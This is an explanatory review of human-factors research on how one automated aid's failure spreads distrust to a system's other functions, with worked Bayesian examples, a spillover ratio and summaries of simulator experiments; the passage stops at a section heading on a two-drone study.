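# Contagion bias in human trust: how one failure lowers trust in a system's other functions, and whether modular design limits it

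## What does it mean for distrust to spread from one function to another?

Contagion bias is a loss of trust in one part of an automated system caused by the failure of another part. For example, a car might have adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts towards the line. One morning the cruise control fails to slow for a lorry, and the driver has to brake hard. The lane keeping works that morning, as it has without a fault for a year. If she now trusts the lane keeping less because the cruise control failed, her distrust has spread from one function to the other.

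She may trust the other aid as much as she did the day before, trust it somewhat less, or switch it off because she has decided that the car is unreliable. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, introduce the problem with nearly the same pair of aids. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have put versions of it to operators of simulated aircraft and to people who imagine themselves as airline passengers. Interpreting their answers requires distinguishing the driver's attitude from her actions, and both from how well the aid works.

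### Trust and the behaviour that follows from it

Most of these researchers use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The driver trusts her lane keeping if she expects it to hold the car in its lane on a wet bend, where she would be in danger if it failed. The definition doesn't apply when the car is parked, because she then faces neither uncertainty nor danger from the lane keeping.

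Trust is an attitude, and people do not always act on it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. The driver may trust the lane keeping and still steer by hand because she is confident of her own steering, or because switching the aid on isn't worth the trouble for a two-minute trip. She may also doubt it but leave it on because she is busy with something else.

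People respond to aids that give warnings in two ways, which *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) defines for drivers with a collision warning. Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alarm, as when the warning sounds and the driver brakes. Reliance is staying passive while the aid is silent, as when a driver hears no warning and so takes her eyes off the road to change the radio station. Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" more loosely for handing any task over to a machine. "Use" is a better word for that, and the only one of these terms that suits an aid like cruise control, which mostly performs a task and rarely gives warnings.

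A warning aid can signal a problem that is absent (a false alarm) or stay silent about one that is present (a miss). A collision warning that sounds on an empty road is a false alarm. If the car ahead brakes sharply and no warning comes, that is a miss. A driver who has heard many false alarms has reason to doubt the next alarm, so she should comply less. If the aid has missed real hazards, she has reason to doubt its silence, so she should rely on it less and watch the road more.

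Lees and Lee distinguish unnecessary alarms from false alarms. An alarm is unnecessary when the driver sees no danger but can tell what set it off, such as a car pulling into a parking space. They reserve "false alarm" for alarms that look random to the driver. A simple count of errors combines the two, although they give the driver quite different information about what is wrong with the aid.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is. If lane keeping holds the lane on 95 of 100 bends, a driver with calibrated trust expects it to fail on about one bend in 20 and keeps her hands near the wheel. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, which leads people to misuse the machine. They call trust that falls short of those capabilities distrust, which leads people to leave a good machine unused. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines the ideal more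 strictly, as an exact match between a user's trust and the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

Calibrated trust is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee good results. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting findings on whether it improves the joint performance of people and machines. If a person and a machine tend to succeed and fail on the same cases, it makes little difference whether the person follows the machine or their own judgment.

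### Two patterns of trust in a system with several parts

So far we have considered one aid and one attitude towards it. A modern car has several aids, so we need to define what counts as one. Lopez and colleagues define a component as a function or aid that a user can tell apart from the others in the system. Adaptive cruise control may run on many algorithms, but it is one component because the driver uses it as a single function with a single switch. Components defined this way may be quite different from the parts shown in the car's wiring diagram.

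Trust is component-specific when a person's trust in each component depends only on that component's own record. After the incident with the lorry, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust in the cruise control but trusts the lane keeping as much as before. Trust is system-wide when the record of any one component affects trust in all of them. A driver with system-wide trust also loses trust in the lane keeping, and perhaps in the parking sensors.

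These two drivers differ in what Lee and See called functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions. When specificity is low, trust reflects the system as a whole, so it can be accurate on average but wrong about each function. Suppose the cruise control works 60% of the time and the lane keeping 100% of the time, and a driver expects 80% from each. She overtrusts the cruise control and distrusts the lane keeping. System-wide trust can therefore raise trust in a faulty component as well as lower trust in a sound one.

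In contagion, the downward half of this, trust in a sound component falls because another component fails. The literature also calls this finding the "pull-down effect". Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, write of trust in the other devices being "pulled down", a phrase other authors have turned into "the pull-down effect". Mator and Piper use "contagion effect" in the title of *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a study design for pilots who supervise several uncrewed aircraft. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* refers to the "contagion effects" of false alarms and misses.

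A failure can also raise trust in another function. After the cruise control fails, the driver may value the lane keeping more because it looks good by comparison, which is a contrast effect. Lopez and colleagues count such a rise as system-wide trust because trust in a component has changed although its own record has not. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that the label "system-wide" can describe either a rise or a fall in trust.

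The term "system-wide trust" also covers any amount of carry-over. After another function fails, a driver who trusts her lane keeping slightly less and a driver who never uses it again both show system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues describe operators who treat all the other aids as unreliable once one proves unreliable. Lopez and colleagues, describing much the same literature, say that people also lose trust in the sound components, but by a lesser amount.

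### How researchers measure the spread

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as brain activity. Research on contagion mostly uses self-report and behaviour.

Self-report here means a rating for each component, since a single score for "the car" could not show whether people trust some of its parts less than others. Lopez and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted the automation in each room of a simulated smart home. Rice and colleagues asked people to rate each of five devices on an imagined flight, including the autopilot and the landing gear, from −3 for extreme distrust to +3 for extreme trust. Zero is the bottom of the first scale and the neutral middle of the second, so only the second lets people report active distrust. The second scale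 also treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although the National Academies cite evidence that the two are related but separate attitudes.

Asking one question per component is quick and perhaps the only practical choice when there are four or five components to rate, but it gives limited information. Kohn and colleagues complain that researchers in this field too often write their own questions without validating them, and that a measure may capture a different facet of trust from the one its users intended. A person who gives the landing gear a low mark may doubt the landing gear or the airline, or may simply be annoyed. Rating devices one after another may also lead her to compare them, which she would not necessarily do during a flight.

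Behaviour gives a longer list of measures:

- Use is the share of occasions on which a person hands a task to a given component. Some researchers also count overrides, where she hands the task over and then does it again by hand.
- Agreement is how often her decision follows the aid's advice.
- Checking is how often she looks at the raw information, such as the gauge itself, before acting on what the aid indicates.
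- Response time is how long she takes to act on an alarm. Hesitation over an alarm from a sound aid can be a sign of doubt.

Agreement need not be all or nothing. Where the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give as

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

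where A is the person's first estimate, R the machine's recommendation and B her second estimate. If she first guesses 40, the machine recommends 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice and a weight of 1 that she adopted it whole. With two advisers, one sound and one faulty, a researcher could calculate a weight for each and see whether the sound adviser lost influence when the faulty one went wrong.

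People's trust ratings do not always match their behaviour. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the relation between the two as usually positive but widely varying in strength, and Love and colleagues cite some studies that found a close match and others that found a large gap. Part of the reason is that workload and self-confidence also affect whether people act on their trust. Another is that a rating is a broad impression, usually given after the event, whereas agreement and use record what people did in each case. This difference is central to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

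People may also use something for reasons unrelated to trust. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but consulted the AI systems more, because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. People can also stop using something they still trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that can run safely only if every subsystem works. When one subsystem fails, a sensible operator shuts down the rest, though her trust in them may not have changed.

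Behaviour is therefore not a reliable guide to attitude. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that two people can make the same decision to rely on a machine while one thinks it trustworthy and the other does not. Ratings are no better as a guide to action, and Rice and colleagues, whose own data are ratings, warn that what people say and what they would do can differ. If the driver gives her lane keeping a lower mark after the cruise control fails, contagion has affected her attitude, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether she will also stop using lane keeping.

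### The spillover ratio

Since "system-wide" covers everything from a slight dip to a collapse, a comparison of studies needs a number for the degree of contagion. The spillover ratio supplies one:

spillover ratio = change of trust in the sound component / change of trust in the failed component

Suppose that trust in the failed aid falls from 80 to 40 and trust in the sound aid falls from 80 to 70. Dividing the second change by the first (−10/−40) gives a ratio of 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the loss spread to the sound aid. The ratio would be 0 (no contagion) if trust in the sound aid had stayed at 80, 1 (complete contagion) if it had fallen to 40, and −0.25 (a contrast effect, shown by the minus sign) if it had risen to 90. The ratio is this report's own measure for comparing studies.

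The ratio is convenient mainly because the units cancel. On a scale from −3 to +3, the same falls would be 2.4 points and 0.6 points, and the ratio would still be 0.25, as long as people spread their answers over the two scales in the same way. If a study compares a group that experienced a failure with one that did not, the differences between the group averages can replace the changes. However, one cannot divide a change in behaviour by a change in a rating.

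The ratio can be high even when people lose little trust. If trust in the failed aid falls from 80 to 78 and trust in the sound one from 80 to 79, the ratio is 0.5, which looks like heavy contagion although neither rating changed much. The ratio also comes out too high if the failed aid started near the bottom of the scale, because its rating had little room to fall. And because the ratio is based on averages, it doesn't show how individual drivers reacted, which a designer would want to know. If every driver's trust in the failed aid fell by 40 points, a ratio of 0.25 could mean that every driver lowered her rating of the lane keeping by ten points, or that one driver in four lowered it by 40 and the other three didn't change it.

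Calling this spread of distrust a bias assumes that the functions are independent, so that a failure of the cruise control is no evidence about whether the lane keeping works. If both depend on the same camera, a driver who doubts the lane keeping after the cruise control fails may have good reason to.

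## When is it reasonable to trust a second function less after the first fails?

The failure of one function is evidence about another only if the two may share something that can make both fail. Cruise control and lane keeping, for example, might share a camera, an AI model, a careless maker or a missed service at the garage. The driver usually doesn't know whether they share anything, but she can still use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to decide how far to lower her trust.

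### A worked example

Call the function that fails A and the other one B. Suppose that the car is new, and that the driver sees a 10% chance of a hidden flaw common to A and B. With the flaw, each function fails half the time. Without it, each fails 2% of the time. Before she has used either, she should expect B to fail at a rate of

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%

Then A fails the first time she uses it. Flawed cars produce such failures far more often than sound ones, so the flaw is now much more probable:

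P(flaw, given that A failed) = (0.10 × 0.50) / 0.068 = 0.735, or 73.5%

B's expected failure rate becomes 0.735 × 0.50 + 0.265 × 0.02, or about 37%. It is therefore reasonable for her to trust B less after A fails, even though she has never used B.

Suppose B then works five times in a row. A flawed B would do this about 3% of the time and a sound B about 90% of the time. The probability of the flaw falls to 8.8%, and B's expected failure rate falls to 6.2%, slightly below its starting value.

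It is easier to see why in terms of odds. The failure of A multiplies the odds of a flaw by 25 (0.50/0.02), and each success of B multiplies them by about a half (0.50/0.98). Five successes therefore cancel one failure, and they do so whether they come before it or after it. The more often B has already worked, the less A's failure should matter:

| Times B has worked | B's expected failure rate before A fails | B's expected failure rate after A fails once |
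|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 37% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 22% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

If A and B cannot share a flaw, the odds of a shared flaw are zero and stay zero when multiplied by 25, so B's expected failure rate remains 2% after A fails.

So it can be rational to distrust B if it is untested, but usually not if it has a long good record. The driver whose lane keeping has worked for a year has a record well beyond the bottom row of the table. Real trust seems to change in broadly the same way, at least over time. Kraus et al. describe early trust in a new technology as vague and quick to change with new information, and say it settles as the user gains experience. This doesn't show that people adjust their trust by the right amount.

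The word "usually" allows for two exceptions. First, a long record is evidence only against flaws that were present throughout it. If a stone cracks the shared camera this morning, last year's successes are irrelevant. Suppose the chance of a new shared fault on any given day is one in a thousand. A's failure raises that chance to about 2.4%, and B's expected failure rate rises from 2.0% to 3.2%, however long B has worked. The rise is small only because such faults are rare. Second, successes count as evidence only if a flawed B might have failed on those occasions. A year of driving on straight, well-marked roads is weak evidence about lane keeping on a wet bend.

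In this example, A's own expected failure rate after it fails is also 37%, because the common flaw is the only thing the driver is unsure about. The spillover ratio, calculated from expected failure rates, is therefore 1, so complete contagion is the correct response. If each function also has a 10% chance of a flaw of its own, and a function with either kind of flaw fails half the time, A's failure may be due to A alone, and the correct ratio drops to 0.47. A positive ratio in an experiment is therefore not proof of bias unless it is higher than the participants' evidence justified.

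### What an experiment must control

There are two ways to judge the new owner's 37% estimate of B's failure rate. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a person has several models of a machine and isn't sure which is true. The person's overall probability of success is the average of the chances of success under each model, weighted by how likely the person thinks each model is. The worked example has two models, a flawed car and a sound one. Zahedi and colleagues judge the overall probability by its calibration. If the car is sound, B fails 2% of the time, so an owner who expects 37% trusts it too little.

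Someone can reason correctly from what she knows and still distrust a second function that turns out to work, just as someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely has not erred if the day stays dry. To call her distrust a bias, we need a standard that depends on her evidence. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) supply one in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They ask whether a perfectly rational person, given only the information that participants had, could have worked out the best response. If not, the researchers running the experiment cannot blame a poor result on bias.

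Many experiments fail this test. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave at least one group of participants enough information to support such a conclusion.

In studies of contagion, the missing information is most likely to be whether functions A and B are independent. If researchers don't tell participants how A and B are related, participants have to guess the chance that they share a flaw. One person may guess 1% and another 30%, and each guess justifies a different loss of trust in B. If researchers say that A and B are independent, A's failure should not change trust in B, so any fall it causes is an error. This holds only if participants understood and believed the statement, so researchers should ask whether they did.

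Such beliefs can come from a system's interface as well as from wording. Lopez and colleagues point out that people learn from the interface how a system divides into parts. In their simulated smart home, some participants had one voice assistant for all four rooms and others had a different assistant for each room. A participant with a single assistant could reasonably suspect that whatever went wrong with the lighting in one room might also affect the other rooms.

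Experimenters must also control how many times B works, whether participants can tell that it worked, and whether it keeps working after A begins to fail. Lopez and colleagues did this well, since all four rooms worked perfectly throughout the first block of trials and participants received feedback after each trial. People who only read about a device and then rate it have no record of B's performance, which puts them in the top row of the table.

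Trust ratings are also hard to interpret because no rating is the correct one. This hardly matters when participants know that A and B are independent, because their rating of B should then stay the same after A fails, whatever the scale. But when A and B might share a flaw, nobody can say whether a fall from 80 to 70 is too large. Researchers would do better to ask how often participants expect B to fail. They could also pay for the answers using what Hullman and colleagues call a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe.

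Contagion is a bias when trust in the second function falls further than its own record and the possible shared causes of failure justify. The clearest case is a participant who knows the functions are independent and has watched the second one work many times, but still trusts it less after the first fails.

### How trust carries over between tasks

Bayes' rule sets out how people should adjust their trust, but Soh, Xie and colleagues studied how they actually do in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018). They had 32 people watch a robot perform some tasks and rate their trust in it for others. In the household version, a real robot picked up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup, or navigated a mock apartment. In the driving version, participants wore a headset and rode in a virtual autonomous car that parked itself or handled junctions, merging lanes and roundabouts.

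Each participant sorted twelve tasks by category and difficulty, then rated trust in the robot for three of them on a seven-point scale. The participant then watched the robot succeed at both or fail at both of two other tasks, which were of the same category and difficulty, and rated the three tasks again. The researchers kept the failures mild, such as a robot failing to grasp an object or a car stopping short of its parking space, so that participants would not lose all trust in the robot.

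Participants' levels of trust in two tasks were closer when the tasks were similar. In the household version, after participants watched one task, their trust in an unseen task differed from their trust in the watched one by 0.28 points if both were in the same category and by 1.78 points if they were not. Trust also changed more within a category than across categories, and the driving version gave the same pattern. Soh and colleagues report that the change across categories was also reliably above zero. This is weak evidence of transfer because they define change as an absolute difference, and random variation in the ratings would also make the average absolute difference greater than zero.

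Participants who had seen the robot succeed also extended their trust more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving version, the gap from the watched task was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. After failures, the case most relevant to contagion, the pattern seemed to reverse, with distrust carrying over more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

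This loss of trust looks reasonable. The same robot performed every household task, so a failure at one was evidence about the others. One participant reasoned that a robot unable to get around a stationary object probably couldn't follow a moving one, which seems fair.

Soh and colleagues then built mathematical models in which a person has a separate level of trust for each task. The simplest of these is a Gaussian process, a standard statistical tool for estimating an unknown function from a few observations. It works in four steps:

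1. The model converts a short description of each task, such as "pick and place a glass cup", into a point in space. It learns from participants' ratings how to arrange the points, and similar tasks end up close together.
2. It calculates the similarity of two tasks from the distance d between them, as similarity = exp(−d²). Identical tasks have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 1 the similarity is 0.37, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.02.
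3. When the person sees the robot succeed or fail, Bayes' rule raises or lowers an underlying score for that task. The scores of other tasks move in the same direction, by less if they are less similar.
4. The model converts each score into a level of trust between 0 and 1.

After a single observation, the shift in another task's score divided by the shift in the observed task's score equals the similarity between the two tasks. Similarity therefore acts as the spillover ratio, but for the underlying scores rather than for ratings. Because similarity, exp(−d²), is always positive, one failure can never raise trust in another task, so the model cannot produce a contrast effect at that stage.

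Similarity between two tasks is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why success on a hard task raises trust in an easy one more than success on an easy task raises trust in a hard one. The researchers therefore gave the model imaginary past successes and failures, which set its starting level of trust low for tasks that look difficult.

Soh and colleagues tested the models on participants whose data they had held back, measuring average error on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a single level of trust for all tasks had an error of 0.182 in the household version and 0.208 in driving. The Gaussian process with the imaginary experience had lower errors, 0.161 and 0.176. Without that experience, its errors were 0.175 and 0.208, so in driving, similarity alone did not improve predictions for new participants. A version that added a neural network to correct the Bayesian updates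 did about as well as the best of the other models in both settings, and Soh and colleagues conclude from this that trust is not purely Bayesian.

One weakness of the model is that it estimates how similar tasks are from the wording of their descriptions. It predicted a trust level of 0.83 for a robot asked to "navigate to the moon". Similar wording doesn't guarantee that two tasks share a cause of failure. If two tasks sound quite different but depend on the same camera, a person who judged by the descriptions would transfer too little distrust from one to the other.

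People do seem to give some weight to underlying similarities between tasks. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, recruited 400 people online to work with a simulated drone. The results on transfer come from the 200 who believed that a robot chose where the drone went. They first watched the drone search for targets in good and bad weather. They then judged it at mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather but involved no choice between safe and risky options, and at fighting fires, which involved that choice but needed a different skill.

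On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of the drone's capability differed by 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting. For ratings of its appetite for risk, the differences were 0.22 and 0.16. Each belief carried over slightly better to the task where it was relevant, capability to mapping and risk to fire-fighting. Xie and colleagues also recorded whether participants let the drone decide or gave up points to take control. Beliefs about capability and risk helped to predict those choices, and overall trust alone predicted them less well.

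An older result fits the Bayesian standard more closely. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators of a simulated industrial plant who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component in the same system. However, FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to repeat the work, in 2021, and records it as failed because the data were inconsistent with the original patterns. The entry does not separately report whether the finding on the spread of distrust was replicated.

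People also differ in how they learn from a machine's errors. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people rate their trust in an automated threat detector after each of 100 trials. The detector was right on 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the participant's group. The ratings fell into three patterns: some people updated their trust roughly in line with Bayes' rule, some swung sharply up and down, and some had very low trust throughout. The study involved only one automated aid, so it doesn't show how these people would treat a second. But if the same types exist among users of larger systems, an average spillover ratio may include both people who are reasoning soundly and people who are making errors.

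### Is a general drop in trust a sensible rule?

One objection is that this asks too much of users, who seldom know a system's architecture and don't work out Bayes' rule while driving. Lee and See argue that trust is useful precisely because it guides people when a machine is too complex for them to understand fully. A driver can trust the whole car less after one failure without knowing anything about its sensors. Doing so is also safer, because unnecessary steering takes little effort, whereas misplaced trust in the lane keeping could kill her.

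The objection is right about the new car. If the owner has no record of B to go on, the example supports her becoming wary of everything after A fails. But the example already accounts for her ignorance of the architecture by including a 10% chance of a common flaw. A more suspicious owner might start at 30%, and people may well start higher with AI than with other people if they generalise more from its errors. Starting at 30%, she should expect B to fail 46% of the time after A fails, but only 2.6% of the time once B has worked ten times. She can reach the lower estimate by seeing that B keeps working, without knowing how the car is designed.

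It is reasonable for a driver to trust all of a car's functions less just after one fails, but not to do so permanently. If she lowers her trust in a function that has worked for a year, or keeps it low while the second function succeeds repeatedly, she is ignoring evidence she already has. To be careful with little effort, she can keep her hands on the wheel for the next few bends and see how the lane keeping does.

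The objection is stronger where failures are rare. Suppose that a common flaw raises each function's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. One failure of A then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 10, and B would need about 2,560 successes to cancel that increase. Few users will see that many, and airline passengers can't see most of them. These users have to rely on engineers to find out whether the functions share causes of failure. Without that information, a little lasting doubt about B is justified. If the chance of a common flaw was initially 10%, B's expected failure rate rises from about 2 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. That might be a good reason for an airline to inspect the landing gear, but it is a poor reason for a passenger who trusted the landing gear to start distrusting it.

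## What happens when operators watch one automated aid fail among several?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have given participants several automated aids in a simulated plant or aircraft, made one unreliable and kept the others perfect. Participants can watch all the aids at work, whereas airline passengers see little of an aircraft's automation. In the earliest experiments, the unreliable aid didn't change how participants treated the perfect ones, but in most later experiments it did.

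### Separate trust in a simulated plant

Lee and Moray published the earliest of these experiments in 1992 and 1994. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Lopez and colleagues describe it, the plant had three subsystems, and participants could control each one by hand or leave it to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two worked perfectly. Participants lost trust in the faulty subsystem but not in the other two, a spillover ratio of about 0.

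These results come from participants' ratings of each subsystem, but on this plant the ratings were closely related to behaviour. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised, reported four experiments. In the first, a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials. In the second, Lee used a time-series model, in which each trial depends partly on earlier ones, to predict how much participants used the automatic controllers from their trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. The third experiment confirmed this under different faults, and in the fourth, participants checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

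The individual biases corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation. Someone who dislikes automation may rate all three controllers low from the start, and an enthusiast may rate all three high. The ratings would then be correlated across participants even if no distrust had spread. So in later studies, similar ratings for several aids aren't enough to show contagion. Researchers also need to show that trust in a working aid fell after another aid failed, or that it was lower than in a group whose aids all worked.

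Lee and Moray's result shows that people can keep their trust in subsystems separate, but not that they always do. A slight loss of trust in the working subsystems could easily go undetected in a small experiment. The result is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread between two functions of one component but not to an independent component.

### Do operators average their aids?

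Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, used a different task and came to the opposite conclusion, that participants combined their experience of two automated aids into a single impression of the system's reliability rather than judging each aid separately. The 36 participants followed a moving target on a screen, which simulated flying an uncrewed aircraft, while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. The two aids differed in reliability.

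*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), which later authors usually date to 2010, is the journal article most often cited for the effect of one unreliable aid on trust in others. According to Rice and colleagues, the aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and participants could accept or ignore their recommendations. An unreliable aid reduced trust in a perfect one, which the researchers inferred from participants' behavior rather than from ratings.

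Suppose a participant forms a single impression of both aids by averaging their reliability. If one aid is right 100% of the time and the other 75%, she treats both as 87.5% reliable. She trusts each aid 12.5 points less than someone whose two aids are both perfect, so the spillover ratio is 1.

Lopez and colleagues hold that the reliable aids lost less trust than the unreliable one. If so, the ratio of trust lost in the reliable aids to trust lost in the unreliable one would be between 0 and 1, and participants would still distinguish between the aids, but not enough.

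If people do average, the number of aids makes a large difference to how much trust each perfect aid loses. The table shows this for systems in which one aid is 70% reliable and all the others are perfect:

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Trust lost by each perfect aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points |

The spillover ratio is 1 in every row, but each doubling of the number of aids halves the loss. An experiment with only two aids is therefore most likely to detect averaging, but it may exaggerate the effect in a cockpit with many instruments. Rice and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the two-gauge experiment, in which the unreliable aid made up half the system. They also note that the sample was small and came from a single university.

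Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the tracking task, and the faulty aid now missed problems instead of raising false alarms. Participants still trusted the perfect aids less. The effect therefore doesn't depend on having only two gauges, on false alarms or on the workload of a second task. Ruling out that workload is useful because a busy operator might treat all her aids as one simply to save effort.

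*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also describes an experiment with four gauges and aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better when they were given information and feedback about the aids, but their rates of agreement with the aids still followed a largely system-wide pattern. The experiment and its authors overlap so much with Rice and Geels's that the two may share data, so it would be unsafe to count them as separate confirmations.

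Agreement has an advantage over a trust rating because the right rate is known when an aid is perfect: participants should always agree with it. But a participant may disagree because she misread the gauge, or agree because she read it correctly and ignored the aid. Low agreement with a perfect aid is therefore evidence of contagion only if it is lower than among participants whose other aids also work.

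### Does feedback make the distrust irrational?

Feedback lets participants learn each aid's record. Without it, a participant may not know whether the second aid was right. Some doubt about it is reasonable, since the aids look alike and do the same job, and she might well suspect that they run the same software.

Suppose an operator knows that the first aid is wrong 30% of the time, and thinks it equally likely that the second aid shares this fault or is perfect. If the second aid shares the fault, it has a 2.8% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.7¹⁰ = 0.028). After she sees it make ten correct recommendations, the probability of a shared fault falls from 50% to 2.7%, and she should expect the second aid to be wrong less than 1% of the time. Further errors by the first aid don't change this, because she already knows its error rate.

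Geels and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of bias than the two-gauge result, at least for participants who received feedback on every aid and understood it. Lopez and colleagues describe a similar outcome in a drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016). Feedback on each component's performance stopped participants from trusting all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones. This outcome fits partial contagion better than a simple average.

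### Do false alarms spread more distrust than misses?

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then used eight gauges in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). A conference version, *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, appeared the same year. Each gauge had an aid that gave recommendations. When the first gauge's aid was unreliable, it was right 70% of the time and made only one kind of error, either false alarms or misses. The other seven aids were always right. Rice and colleagues add that the first gauge's aid was also always right for some participants, which provides the comparison needed to measure contagion. They also say the sample was larger than in the earlier experiments.

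The researchers combined the idea of system-wide trust with a model by Joachim Meyer, who distinguished compliance with an aid's alarms from reliance on its silence. Consider a gauge that an operator checks 100 times, and suppose that there is a real problem on 50 of those occasions. An aid that is 70% reliable makes 30 errors:

- If all 30 errors are false alarms, the aid sounds 80 times and is right on 50 of them, or 62.5%. It is silent 20 times and is right every time.
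- If all 30 errors are misses, the aid sounds 20 times and is right every time. It is silent 80 times and is right on 50 of them, or 62.5%.

False alarms therefore give the operator no reason to rely less on that aid's silence, and misses give her no reason to comply less with its alarms. If distrust spread to the other seven aids in the same selective way, its false alarms would reduce compliance with them, and its misses would reduce reliance on them.

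Both kinds of error caused contagion to the perfect aids, but false alarms caused more of it, in both compliance and reliance. After false alarms from the first gauge, participants were less willing to act on alarms from the other gauges and less willing to assume that nothing was wrong when those gauges were silent.

The loss of reliance is difficult to justify as an inference about a shared cause. An obvious cause of frequent false alarms is a threshold set too low. If all eight aids shared that setting, the other seven would also sound too easily, and their silence would be even better evidence that nothing was wrong. Participants should then have complied less with alarms but relied more on silence. Doing less of both would make sense only if they suspected a more general fault, such as bad sensors. They may simply have concluded that the aids were no good.

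False alarms may have done more damage than misses because people notice them more. A false alarm calls attention to a gauge that is working normally, so the operator can see the mistake when she looks. A miss produces no signal, so she notices it only if she is checking the gauge anyway or gets feedback afterwards.

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for this difference. Its participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. If people overlook 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses, for example, they notice 24 of 30 false alarms but only 15 of 30 misses. Two equally reliable aids would then seem quite different to the person using them. The same difference could have affected the eight-gauge experiment, although the 2019 study used another task and its ratio may not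 apply there.

False alarms and misses also affect people differently when there is only one aid to judge. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on such asymmetries as background to its experiment on avoiding drone collisions. The eight-gauge result may therefore reflect how strongly people react to false alarms as much as how distrust spreads. The spillover ratio would separate these two effects. If false alarms lower trust in the faulty aid by 40 points and in the others by 10, while misses lower it by 20 and 5, the ratio is 0.25 in both cases, so false alarms would cause more distrust without a larger share of it spreading.

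### How do operators divide their attention?

Foroughi and colleagues also used eye tracking to examine where 96 participants looked while monitoring three automated displays in a simulated control task, with automation that was 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each participant did the task under both high and low workload, and the researchers recorded how many of the automation's failures the participant detected.

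Participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. They detected failures at about the same rate whichever display failed, although they detected fewer under high workload. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people monitoring several displays treat them as one system by default.

Equal attention looks wasteful. If each display handles 100 events, the three produce 30, 15 and 5 failures, so the worst display accounts for 60% of failures and the best for 10%, but each received about a third of the attention. Lee's participants checked automation more often when they distrusted it. If people do the same with displays, those who look at all three equally presumably trust them about equally.

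Equal attention has other possible explanations. Participants may not have worked out which display was the least reliable, since they overlooked some of its errors. They may also have known but found it easier to look at each display in turn, in which case equal attention wouldn't necessarily mean equal trust.

The experiment also had no perfect display, and every participant saw all three levels of reliability together. It therefore can't show whether participants would have scrutinised the 95% display less if the other displays had been more reliable. Lopez and colleagues count this experiment as a replication of the pull-down effect, but the data don't establish that, because people may treat several displays alike without having lost trust in the best one.

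### A recent test with two drones

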